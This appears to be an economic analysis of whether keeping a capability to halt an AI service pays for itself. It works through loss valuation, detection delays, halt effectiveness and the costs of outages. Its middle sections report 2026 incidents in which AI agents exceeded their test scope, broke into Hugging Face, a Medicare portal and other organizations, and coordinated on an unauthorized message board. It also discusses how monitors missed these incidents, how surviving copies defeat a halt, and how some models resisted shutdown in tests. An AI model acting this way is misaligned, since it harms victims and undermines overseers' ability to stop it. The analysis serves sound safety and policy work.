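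Recurring losses are easier to estimate than catastrophes because analysts can count them, but they are a weaker argument for a full halt. Jackson's suggestions for companies include limits on how fast agents can act and kill switches for individual agents. Activating such narrow controls could cost a tiny fraction of the base case's $1 billion, so an analyst should value them separately.

### Turning deaths into money

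If an event might kill people, L has to include those deaths in the same unit as the other losses. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their own chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. This $10 million is the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and it isn't a price for any particular person's life.

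US agencies value each life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, according to Jones. At that value, an event that kills 1,000 people adds $10 billion to L, and 5,000 deaths with no other damage would account for the entire $50 billion in the base case.

The method works badly for very large risks because it scales up choices about very small ones. By multiplication, someone who values a statistical life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than US output per person of about $85,000 a year. Jones answers that the payment protects decades of remaining life, so people could spread it over many years. But the same multiplication gives $5 million for avoiding a 50% chance of death, and hardly anyone has that much. As people give up more of what they own, each further dollar becomes harder to part with, so the amount they would pay per unit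 of risk falls.

For human extinction, the estimate depends more on the choice of method than on any data. Multiplying the American figure of $10 million a person by eight billion people gives $80 quadrillion. Stix and colleagues use $543.5 trillion, or about $68,000 a person, which is roughly 150 times less. Part of the gap arises because the American figure is too high for poorer countries, where people have less money to give up. But even at $1 million a person, the total is about 15 times the one Stix and colleagues use. None of these totals includes people who would have been born later.

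### Jones's model of spending on extinction risk

Jones models how much people would be willing to give up to reduce the risk from AI, rather than relying on simple multiplication. In the model, a representative person divides each year's income between consumption and reducing that risk. After a set number of years, either extinction happens or the danger passes. Spending more on reducing the risk lowers the chance of extinction but leaves less to consume, and each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

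Money can remove only part of the risk, with diminishing returns. If R₀ is the risk with no spending, m is the share that money could remove and k is the effectiveness of spending, then spending x leaves a risk of:

R = R₀ × [(1 − m) + m·e^(−kx)]

In the baseline, R₀ is 1% and m is one half. Jones sets k so that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The danger arrives after ten years, and the value of a statistical life is $10 million, or about 180 times yearly consumption per person. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this baseline.

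From these numbers, Jones calculates that people would give up about 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk. The typical person will have fewer years left to lose by the time the danger arrives, so he reduces the value of a life to $7.5 million, which after discounting is about 120 times yearly consumption. Multiplying 120 by the 1% risk, and then by one half because only half the risk is removable, gives 0.6.

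In the baseline, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| R₀ is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| R₀ is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
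| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, as in the 80% case, because less money is needed to do most of the job.

The best budget is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. To approximate when this happens, Jones multiplies three numbers: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the willingness to pay as a fraction of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best budget is zero. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would fall to 0.6. With an R₀ of 0.1%, it would be 0.3.

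Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33.1% of the runs. The share of runs with a zero budget depends on the input ranges he chose, so it doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that spending would be wasted. That share fell to 12.8% when he raised the upper limit on R₀ from 2% to 10%.

In a Stanford article by Gilson (2026), Jones says that the right amount to spend on reducing AI risk is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and the article puts it at no less than 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The base case's standing cost of $100 million is about 0.03% of that. This comparison does not show that a shutdown capability is good value, because Jones values risk reduction in general. His model has no terms for detecting an event, deciding to halt or losing a service, and he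 assumes how effective spending is rather than measuring it for any particular safeguard.

At his value of $10 million per life, a switch would only have to lower the risk of extinction by about one in 3.3 million to pay for itself. This assumes a population of 330 million Americans and ten years of the base case's standing cost, which comes to $1 billion. No test could detect a change that small, and whether anyone should base a decision on it is a separate dispute.

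### When the largest loss sets the average

The average loss can depend almost entirely on the worst event an analyst includes, even if extinction is excluded. Analysts often use a Pareto distribution to describe losses that are usually modest and occasionally enormous. With an exponent of 0.7, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare. Larger losses therefore contribute more to the average than smaller ones, and the average would be infinite without an upper limit on losses. A truncated Pareto distribution sets such a limit.

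Suppose that every event costs at least $0.1 billion and that events of all sizes together occur once every five years, so λ is 0.2. The other inputs are the same as in the base case.

| Largest possible loss | Median loss | Mean loss | Net benefit a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $0.27 billion | $1.6 billion | −$175 million |
| $1 trillion | $0.27 billion | $3.5 billion | −$113 million |
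| $10 trillion | $0.27 billion | $7.1 billion | $10 million |
| $100 trillion | $0.27 billion | $14.5 billion | $257 million |

The typical event is the same in every row, but the mean roughly doubles each time the limit rises tenfold. In the last row, fewer than 1% of events cost more than $100 billion, and they account for 89% of the mean. An analyst with records of 100 events from that distribution would have a 45% chance of seeing no event that large. The average of the recorded events would then be far too low, and the analyst couldn't tell this from the records.

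The limit on the loss has to come from an argument about what could happen and what it would cost. If the worst case is extinction, valuing it at $543.5 trillion gives a mean loss of about $24 billion, while valuing it at $80 quadrillion gives about $109 billion. An analyst who publishes a single figure for L should therefore state the largest loss used to calculate it and show how the net benefit changes with other limits.

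## How much of that harm a shutdown would prevent

A halt can't undo damage already done, so the ability to halt a system is worth little to an operator who finds out too late, even when L is very large. The base case uses illustrative values for detection (d), the decision to act (a), whether the action works (w) and the share of the loss it averts (f), but a series of incidents in 2026 provides some evidence about them. The incidents happened while developers were training or testing their systems, so they are an imperfect guide to a service with paying customers.

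### What a day of delay costs

Let D(t) be the damage an event has done by time t. A successful halt at that moment averts everything that would have followed, so:

f = 1 − D(t)/L

Suppose the damage from a base-case event starts at about $49 million and doubles every day until the event ends on day 10, when the damage reaches $50 billion. The other inputs stay the same.

| Day of the halt | Damage done by then | Share averted (f) | Net benefit a year |
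| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $1.6 billion | 0.97 | $113 million |
| 7 | $6.3 billion | 0.88 | $87 million |
| 8 | $12.5 billion | 0.75 | $52 million |
| 9 | $25 billion | 0.5 | −$18 million |
| 10 | $50 billion | 0 | −$158 million |

The base case's f of 0.6 corresponds to a halt about eight days and 16 hours after the start. One more hour of delay at that point costs about $590 million, compared with about $1.4 million for an hour's delay at the very start. Three more hours of delay beyond the base case would eliminate the capability's net benefit.

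Other kinds of harm build up differently. If the same $50 billion of damage accumulated at a steady rate over ten days, a halt on day 5 would avert half of it rather than 97%. If half of the remaining damage occurred each day, as might happen when thieves take the most valuable data first, the same halt would avert only 3%.

The number of OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face roughly doubled each day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that more than 50 agents had joined an unauthorized message board within a few hours on 8 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 were taking part in the attack, which implies a doubling time of less than a day. Part of the growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched during those days, and the number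 of agents only roughly indicates the harm they did.

An analyst can easily count delay twice, for example by treating detection on day 9 as too late and lowering d, then lowering f because halts tend to come late. The analyst can avoid this by counting in d every event that staff detect before day 10 and using f to account for the delay.

### How long discovery took in 2026

The best-documented incidents followed this timeline:

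| Incident | Start | Developer's discovery | Containment | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Break-in from 11 to 13 July, after warning signs from May | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Tests stopped from 19 July, last known copy of the main model family shut down on 29 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Agency began checking the flaw on 14 September | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September |
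| Anthropic models and three organizations | Earliest in April | 23 to 24 July | Cyber tests suspended on 23 July | Victims on 27 July, public on 30 July |

In the Hugging Face case, the agents obtained credentials, limited internal data and private code, according to OpenAI's technical report. The break-in was over by the time OpenAI noticed anything on 19 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had detected the intrusion itself, removed the attackers and rebuilt the affected machines. METR reports that many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it couldn't determine. OpenAI's halt therefore prevented none of the break-in at Hugging Face, although it did cut short a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

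The Medicare portal holds aggregate statistics on Australia's public health insurance, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI recorded the incident 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past runs. The company emailed the agency responsible 29 days later, and the agency didn't see the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. In the doubling example, the damage grows from $98 million to $50 billion in nine days.

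Anthropic found the three break-ins described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the search covered more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic identified all three break-ins within about a day of starting, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Two of the three organizations hadn't noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), so developers can't count on victims to raise the alarm.

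A Google model also gained access to three companies' systems during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The Ukrainian-language article calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incident was in April.

In all three cases in the table, the developer discovered the break-in too late to limit the harm to the victims. If d were 0.5, three independent misses would happen one time in eight, so the record is compatible with the base case. The sample is also biased, because an attack that a monitor stops at once may never become news. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that monitors of the agents' reasoning, which the company used elsewhere, weren't running on these tests. A public service with full monitoring might do better. OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would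 have given more than a day's warning is weaker evidence, since the company had already studied that incident in detail.

### Deciding to act

Detecting a problem doesn't prevent harm unless someone acts on it. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were communicating in ways OpenAI hadn't intended, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. Another team had seen similar behavior in late May, yet the leaders who handled the next alert, on 5 July, didn't grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

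Stopping one internal test would have cost far less than the $1 billion activation cost assumed in the base case. Staff who hesitate to stop a test may hesitate longer to stop a service that many businesses rely on, especially if the warning signs are equally ambiguous.

Governments would face a harder version of this decision. In spring 2025, RAND began a series of exercises in which players advised the US president during an AI crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The runs had 50 participants in total, including 17 current or former government officials, who played members of the National Security Council. Each run lasted about two hours and had two turns:

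- In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin struck vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles.
- In the second, a week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through digital systems worldwide.

In every run, the players wanted to know who was behind the attack before choosing a response. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that might require moving forces towards Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. They identified some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

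In every run, the players also wanted to shut down infected machines, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, which infrastructure to unplug first, or how much harm the shutdown itself would do. But not knowing whether more attacks were coming made them more willing to accept disruptive measures.

The exercises can't provide a value for a. RAND recorded what the players discussed, not how often or how quickly they would have ordered a halt, and it adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. The players also knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so real officials might take longer to suspect that AI was involved.

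Hugging Face had the same attribution problem in July. When it disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model was responsible, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. A victim in that position doesn't know which developer to ask for a halt. In the doubling example, an extra day of attribution would reduce f from 0.6 to 0.2 and turn the base case's $10 million net benefit into a net loss of $102 million a year.

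A year before these incidents, Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs mattered most. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and models might behave differently in tests than in use. Companies' safety frameworks also differed on how to escalate a risk. They recommended clear escalation procedures, regular drills and protected channels for employees to report concerns, and suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting.

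CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) found a related weakness in the US government, which depended on a few companies for technical expertise and on voluntary agreements for information. Such agreements fail when a company doesn't pass on what it knows. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters had revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. Companies can have commercial reasons for such delays, but checking the facts also takes time. OpenAI gave that explanation for its delay in notifying Australia, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

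### Whether the halt works

Whether a halt works depends largely on where copies of the system are running. A developer has the best chance with a hosted model whose weights have never left the developer's machines, but even then it has to find every copy. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything using the family of research models behind most of the attack. Six days later, they had to shut down a version they had missed. OpenAI (2026) had meanwhile announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted access to it.

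A halt can also work only temporarily. After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software offline and rebuilt it. The company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an incident for the moment, from neutralization, which removes the threat. Lifting containment before neutralization restores the original risk.

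If someone has copied the weights, or the system has copied itself, turning off the original leaves the copy running. In the base case, a 6% chance that a working copy exists elsewhere is enough to eliminate the net benefit, assuming the copy does all the remaining damage. Open-weight models normally have such copies, which run independently of the developer.

The same independence can help defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with hosted models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack data, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. A company that relies on a hosted model for defense could lose it when the developer halts the service to stop an attack.

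Some systems run across many machines even though nobody has stolen or published their weights. Axios points out that these systems can't be shut down at a single point. Suppose a system runs at 20 sites, a shutdown at each site works 98% of the time, and one surviving site is enough to continue the harm. If failures are independent, all 20 shutdowns succeed only 67% of the time.

The next table applies the base case to each situation, using illustrative values of w. It again assumes that any surviving copy does all the remaining damage, which is pessimistic because a copy with less hardware may do less harm.

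| Where the system runs | w | Net benefit a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the developer's machines only | 0.7 | $10 million |
| At 20 sites that must all stop | 0.67 | $2 million |
| On the developer's machines, with a 20% chance of a working copy elsewhere | 0.56 | −$24 million |
| On many independent machines, with open weights | 0 | −$158 million |

Licensed chips of the kind proposed in 2024 might let authorities stop copied weights too. According to Axios, existing versions would first need better protection against tampering, and every country with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate.

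A system might also resist being shut down, as some models have in tests, so a switch that works on a cooperative system may be less reliable when it matters most. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as automated systems causing each other to escalate, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system tries to keep control from people. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that suspend trading on a stock exchange, can stop the accidental kind by breaking the connection between the systems. An adversarial system may adapt to each measure and leave dormant copies behind, so he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps.

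The most severe steps go far beyond halting a service. A 2025 RAND study by Michael Vermeer examined worldwide options for stopping a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher lists these as specialized AI tools, an internet shutdown and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. The players in the Robot Insurgency exercises considered a similar range, from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic weapons. The base case's w covers only an ordinary halt, so it excludes all of these options.

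### How much loss is left to avert

The formula for f leaves out damage that occurs after the system stops, but stolen passwords still work after a halt, and the halt does not recover stolen data. After removing the attackers, Hugging Face still had to replace credentials, rebuild machines and advise its users to change their access tokens. If a tenth of the damage that a halt would otherwise avert happens anyway, f in the base case falls from 0.6 to 0.54, and the capability has a net loss of about $7 million a year.

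The most direct way to raise f is to act sooner. On 19 July, agents were still gaining access to OpenAI's own systems more than four hours after the alert that eventually led to their removal. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so up to an hour could pass before they pause anything.

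OpenAI's longer-term goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." Its technical report also describes work on a system that would end a test if the staff on call didn't respond quickly, as well as tools to find and stop particular tests across the company. These plans mainly concern research and testing, where a mistaken halt wouldn't directly affect customers. Anthropic has focused more on whether its monitors can recognize sabotage than on automatic shutdown, according to Axios, although its system can delay a risky action and alert staff.

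In the doubling example, an automatic halt that came eight hours earlier would raise f from 0.6 to 0.68 and add about $23 million a year to the base case's net benefit. One extra false activation every 43 years would cancel that gain.

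## What it costs to keep the capability and to use it

The base case assumes an activation cost of $1 billion and a standing cost of $100 million a year. An analyst can instead build up both figures from smaller parts, and past interruptions to AI services provide some evidence about the activation cost.

### Standing cost

Much of the standing cost is salaries. Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. That is a little over four full-time jobs, or about five and a half after allowing for holidays, illness and training. An illustrative budget for the base case might look like this:

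| Item | What it pays for | Cost a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-call desk | Ten seats, or 55 people at $400,000 each | $22 million |
| Engineering | 50 people at $600,000 each to build and maintain the controls | $30 million |
| Backup | Spare processors for an older version of the model | $30 million |
| Drills | Four tests of the switch | $8 million |
| Security | Protection of the switch against theft and tampering | $10 million |

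Drills are expensive because the only sure test of a switch is to stop the real service. If the service is worth $500 million a day to its users, four five-minute stops cost them about $7 million, and staff time accounts for the other $1 million. Testing the switch on 1% of the traffic would cost users a hundredth as much, but could miss a fault that appears only when everything stops at once.

At an illustrative $2.50 per processor-hour, the backup budget is enough to rent about 1,370 processors. That is too few to run a large service, but the halted model's own processors become available as soon as it stops. The rented processors only need to serve the most important customers until engineers have loaded the older version onto those.

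The switch needs protection because anyone who steals access to it can shut down the service for everyone. Requiring two people to approve each use makes theft harder but slows legitimate halts. A halt by a hijacker counts as a false activation, so S includes only the spending on protection.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives some idea of the staffing involved, but no dollar figures. In the month before it launched Fable 5, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. After the suspension, it announced a new team to monitor reports of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around safeguards) at all hours. Most of this work is meant to prevent harm, so only part of it would belong in S. Even if the payroll stayed the same, the transfers had an opportunity cost, which is the work those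 staff would otherwise have done.

S should include only spending that the developer would otherwise avoid, and developers already need engineers on call for ordinary faults. *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages (Wu, 2026), records 303 disruptions at Anthropic and 175 at OpenAI between January 2025 and October 2026 that affected software developers and lasted from one hour to a day. If half of the on-call desk would exist anyway, S falls by $11 million and the base case's net benefit rises from $10 million to $21 million.

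Customers may have standing costs too. If 100,000 businesses each spent $1,000 a year on a backup provider because of the shutdown capability, S would double and the base case would have a net loss of $90 million. But with outages this common, many businesses already have reason to pay for a backup.

### Lost revenue and lost value

In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. That is about $190 million a day, so the base case's activation cost equals a little over five days of OpenAI's revenue.

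The daily figure measures what customers pay, which differs from what either OpenAI or society would lose in a one-day halt. Subscribers have usually paid in advance, so OpenAI would keep much of the money, and it would save some of the cost of running its models. If customers later left for a rival, OpenAI would lose more, but most of that loss would be the rival's gain. For society as a whole, the only losses from their leaving would be the trouble of switching and any difference in quality.

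Refunds also shift the loss between user and provider without changing the total. Suppose a user pays $1 for a day of service that is worth $5 to them and costs the provider $0.60 to supply. If the provider halts the service and refunds the dollar, the user loses $4 and the provider loses $0.40. Without a refund, the user loses $5 and the provider gains $0.60. The total loss is $4.40 in both cases.

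When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, it offered partial refunds to customers who had subscribed or upgraded between 9 and 14 June, according to VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*. The article reports that customers in the EU, who have a legal right to cancel a digital service within 14 days, had more success getting their money back than Americans did.

Most of the loss in the $5 example is the value users get beyond what they pay, which economists call consumer surplus. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated it by asking US adults how much money they would want in return for giving up all AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 and the median was $11.40. With 115 million adult users, the paper's total is $172 billion a year, or about $470 million a day.

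That sum is in addition to what users pay. People who give up a service also stop paying for it, and their answers already account for this saving, according to *What is generative AI worth?*, a companion web page from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Slides by Collis put the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue from the same kind of tools, so counting only revenue would have missed about 93% of the value.

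The $470 million covers the loss of every chatbot at once, by agreement and with notice, so it can't be used directly as the cost of a halt. Most users who lose only one service can turn to another. The figure also depends heavily on a minority of users. In the slides, 44% of users would give up AI tools for a month for $1, while 12% would refuse $400. Even if each of those 12% wanted exactly $400, they would account for about half of the $98 mean used for 2024. If a developer knew who these users were, it could avoid a large part of the loss by keeping the service running for them alone.

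Users may also misjudge what they would miss. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of office workers who went without language models for four days. It starts from the observation that people often see the scale of a technology only when it breaks down.

### How other fields value an interruption

Electricity planners use the value of lost load, which is what a unit of undelivered electricity would have been worth to customers. For Great Britain, the consultancy London Economics (2013) put it at £16,940 per megawatt-hour at peak times on winter weekdays, more than a hundred times the roughly £150 that households then paid. It based the estimate on a survey that asked households and small businesses to choose between hypothetical power cuts that differed in length, timing and compensation.

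People demand far more money to accept a power cut than they would pay to avoid the same one, so the results of such surveys depend on which question people are asked. The chatbot study measured compensation, which tends to give the higher figure. A ratio of a hundred to one would also be far too high for most AI services. Applied to OpenAI's reported revenue, it would give a loss of $19 billion a day. Many people who lose an AI service can use another one or do the work themselves, whereas few households have a second electricity supply.

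Parametrix, a firm that models outages for insurers, estimated that the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024 caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. This figure understates the total loss because it omits smaller firms and the time that passengers and patients lost, though it could overstate companies' losses if it counts sales that were only delayed by a few days. It probably overstates the cost of an AI halt, since a developer can restart a hosted service centrally.

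Estimates of the cost of government internet shutdowns usually start from GDP. West (2016), at the Brookings Institution, examined 81 shutdowns in 19 countries over one year and put their cost at $2.4 billion or more. He scaled each country's GDP by the shutdown's length, the number of people affected and the size of the digital economy. This method overstates the loss when people catch up on work afterwards or get around the block. It understates the loss by ignoring consumer surplus and any lasting damage to investment.

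An analyst could apply the same method to AI. US GDP is about $85 billion a day, so if 1% of it depended on one AI service and half of that output stopped, the loss would be about $425 million a day. Both percentages are guesses, and doubling either one doubles the estimated loss.

### What happened when AI services stopped

Ordinary outages are a natural test of what a short halt would cost. Wu matched them with public records from blockchains, where developers release programs that trade automatically. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its normal level. Over the next three days it was 82%, 66% and 123%.

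The shortfall over the four days was about 15%, with an uncertainty range from almost nothing to 31%. The rebound on the final day recovered about a quarter of the loss from the first three. That rebound may be chance, and users could have caught up further after the four days, but judging by these figures, they don't seem to postpone everything they can't do during an outage.

Trading programs that were already running carried on as usual. They have to act within milliseconds, far faster than a hosted language model can reply, so they don't use one while they trade. A halt would therefore cost much less where customers use AI to build their products than where the products themselves depend on it. Wu's evidence comes from a narrow group of cryptocurrency developers, and it's impossible to tell from the blockchain which of them were using which AI tools.

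Studies of ordinary investors find smaller effects. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that trading by individual US investors fell by 5.6% in volume and 6.3% in number of trades during ChatGPT outages. Fewer trades don't necessarily mean a loss. If ChatGPT leads investors to copy one another, some of the missing trades may have been unnecessary. But *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) concluded that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run. If so, a long halt would also harm investors who never use AI.

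Early estimates can be badly wrong. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the output of Italian users of GitHub, a platform for sharing code, fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that later work on the ban found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, and that less experienced developers did better on both without ChatGPT. Developers rely on AI far more now, so the Italian result is weak evidence of what a halt would cost in 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust an estimate made within days of one.

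The estimated cost of a shutdown depends as much on what the analyst counts as on the timing. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers, found that AI coding tools raised code changes by a cumulative 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. If losing the tools returned developers to their earlier output, code changes would fall by 64% and releases by 23%. An analyst who measured the loss by code changes would therefore overstate the loss of finished software nearly threefold. Both figures are well below the 90% drop in productivity that a startup founder claimed during a Claude outage, as reported in NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*.

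Counts of complaints are even less useful. Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, received 314,996 user reports about Claude in the first three months of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. ChatGPT drew more than that in a single outage on 3 September, but it has a huge number of users. Anyone can file a report, and one from a person who can't plan a holiday counts as much as one from a company that can't serve its customers.

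### The suspension of Fable 5

The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, much longer than any of these outages, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of what the suspension cost users. Such a figure would be hard to apply to other services, because Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, only three days before the suspension. Customers had had little time to build anything that depended on it, and they could go back to the models they had used the week before. An equally long suspension would probably cost far more for a model that companies had relied on for a year.

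Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Maintaining such a check would have added to Anthropic's ongoing costs but reduced the cost of this suspension. An order based on something else, such as a user's industry, would have needed a different check.

Some losses continued after the suspension ended. For the first week after Fable 5 returned, subscribers could use it for at most half of their weekly allowance without paying extra. Anthropic had also added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and acknowledged that it would block more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, a benchmarking group called BridgeMind claimed that Fable 5's debugging score had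 dropped from 86.2 to 25.9 because so many tasks went to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified the result.

Lasting restrictions of this kind can cost more than the halt. If a service worth $500 million a day lost 2% of that value for a year afterwards, the loss would be about $3.7 billion. That loss belongs in K unless the developer would have added the restrictions anyway, in which case it is a cost of fixing the problem and would arise even without a shutdown capability.

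### Building up the activation cost

The base case's $1 billion can now be a calculation instead of a bare assumption. Let V be the value that users would lose each day if they had no alternative, and T the length of the halt in days. Users recover a share s of that value by switching to another service, and a share p of the remainder by catching up later. Then:

K = V × T × (1 − s) × (1 − p)

With a V of $500 million, a five-day halt, an s of 0.5 and a p of 0.2, K is $1 billion. These values are illustrative, though V is close to the chatbot surplus and the GDP-based figure, and the rebound in Wu's data slightly supports the value of p. The next table varies the situation and keeps the rest of the base case the same.

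| Situation | V | Days | s | p | K | Net benefit a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | $500m | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $1 billion | $10m |
| One-day halt | $500m | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | $160m | $59m |
| 18-day halt | $500m | 18 | 0.7 | 0.1 | $2.4 billion | −$73m |
| Rivals fail at the same time | $500m | 5 | 0 | 0.2 | $2 billion | −$48m |
| Customers have tested backups | $500m | 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | $600m | $33m |
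| Fallback to an older model | $100m | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $200m | $56m |

The capability pays for itself only if K is below about $1.17 billion, so realistic changes in the circumstances of a halt are enough to determine whether it does.

The cost of a halt doesn't rise in proportion to its duration. The 18-day halt costs about 15 times as much as the one-day halt because customers respond differently to the two. In a one-day halt, few switch to a rival, but most can do the work the next day. Over 18 days, many switch, while the rest have work that can't wait. However, a shorter halt can cost more in the end if the developer restarts the system before finding the fault.

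Advance warning would also help users, who could finish urgent work and set up an alternative. Planned maintenance allows for that, but a developer trying to stop an attack can't give a day's notice without letting the attack continue for another day. The order on Fable 5 also took effect immediately. Customers therefore have to prepare before anyone knows a halt is coming, which is the assumption behind the row for tested backups.

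### When the alternatives fail too

A backup is useless if it fails when the main service does. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at about the same time, and *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed in about half an hour, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its data centre in Memphis. Some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI said the Memphis outage had also affected companies that use its computing power, but no one has confirmed that the three services failed for the same reason.

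Cursor, a coding tool that draws on several companies' models, also had problems that morning and blamed them on the failures of Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Having more than one supplier didn't protect it. A customer that wants a real backup has to know which data centres and cloud companies its suppliers share. This can be hard to find out because 95% of the outage reports from AI developers in Wu's registry give no root cause. When developers did state a cause, 27% of the time it was a problem at a cloud company or other upstream supplier.

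Halting one service could bring down the alternatives by sending them millions of extra users. Excess demand accounts for another 19% of the outages with a stated cause. A government might also halt several services on purpose, for example if they all had the same dangerous flaw. In either case, s could fall close to zero, and an analyst who had estimated it from the failure of one service would set K far too low.

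### Falling back to an older model

In the table, falling back to the older model costs a fifth as much as a halt because that model is assumed to keep 80% of the value. Falling back raises the net benefit by about $46 million a year if it stops the harm as reliably as a halt would. This advantage disappears if w falls from 0.7 to about 0.51.

The Fable 5 case suggests that condition may not always hold. The US government issued its order after researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and two models from other developers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the behavior would have remained available even if all users had been returned to an older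 Claude model or Anthropic had halted all its services. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it made the order look unnecessary.

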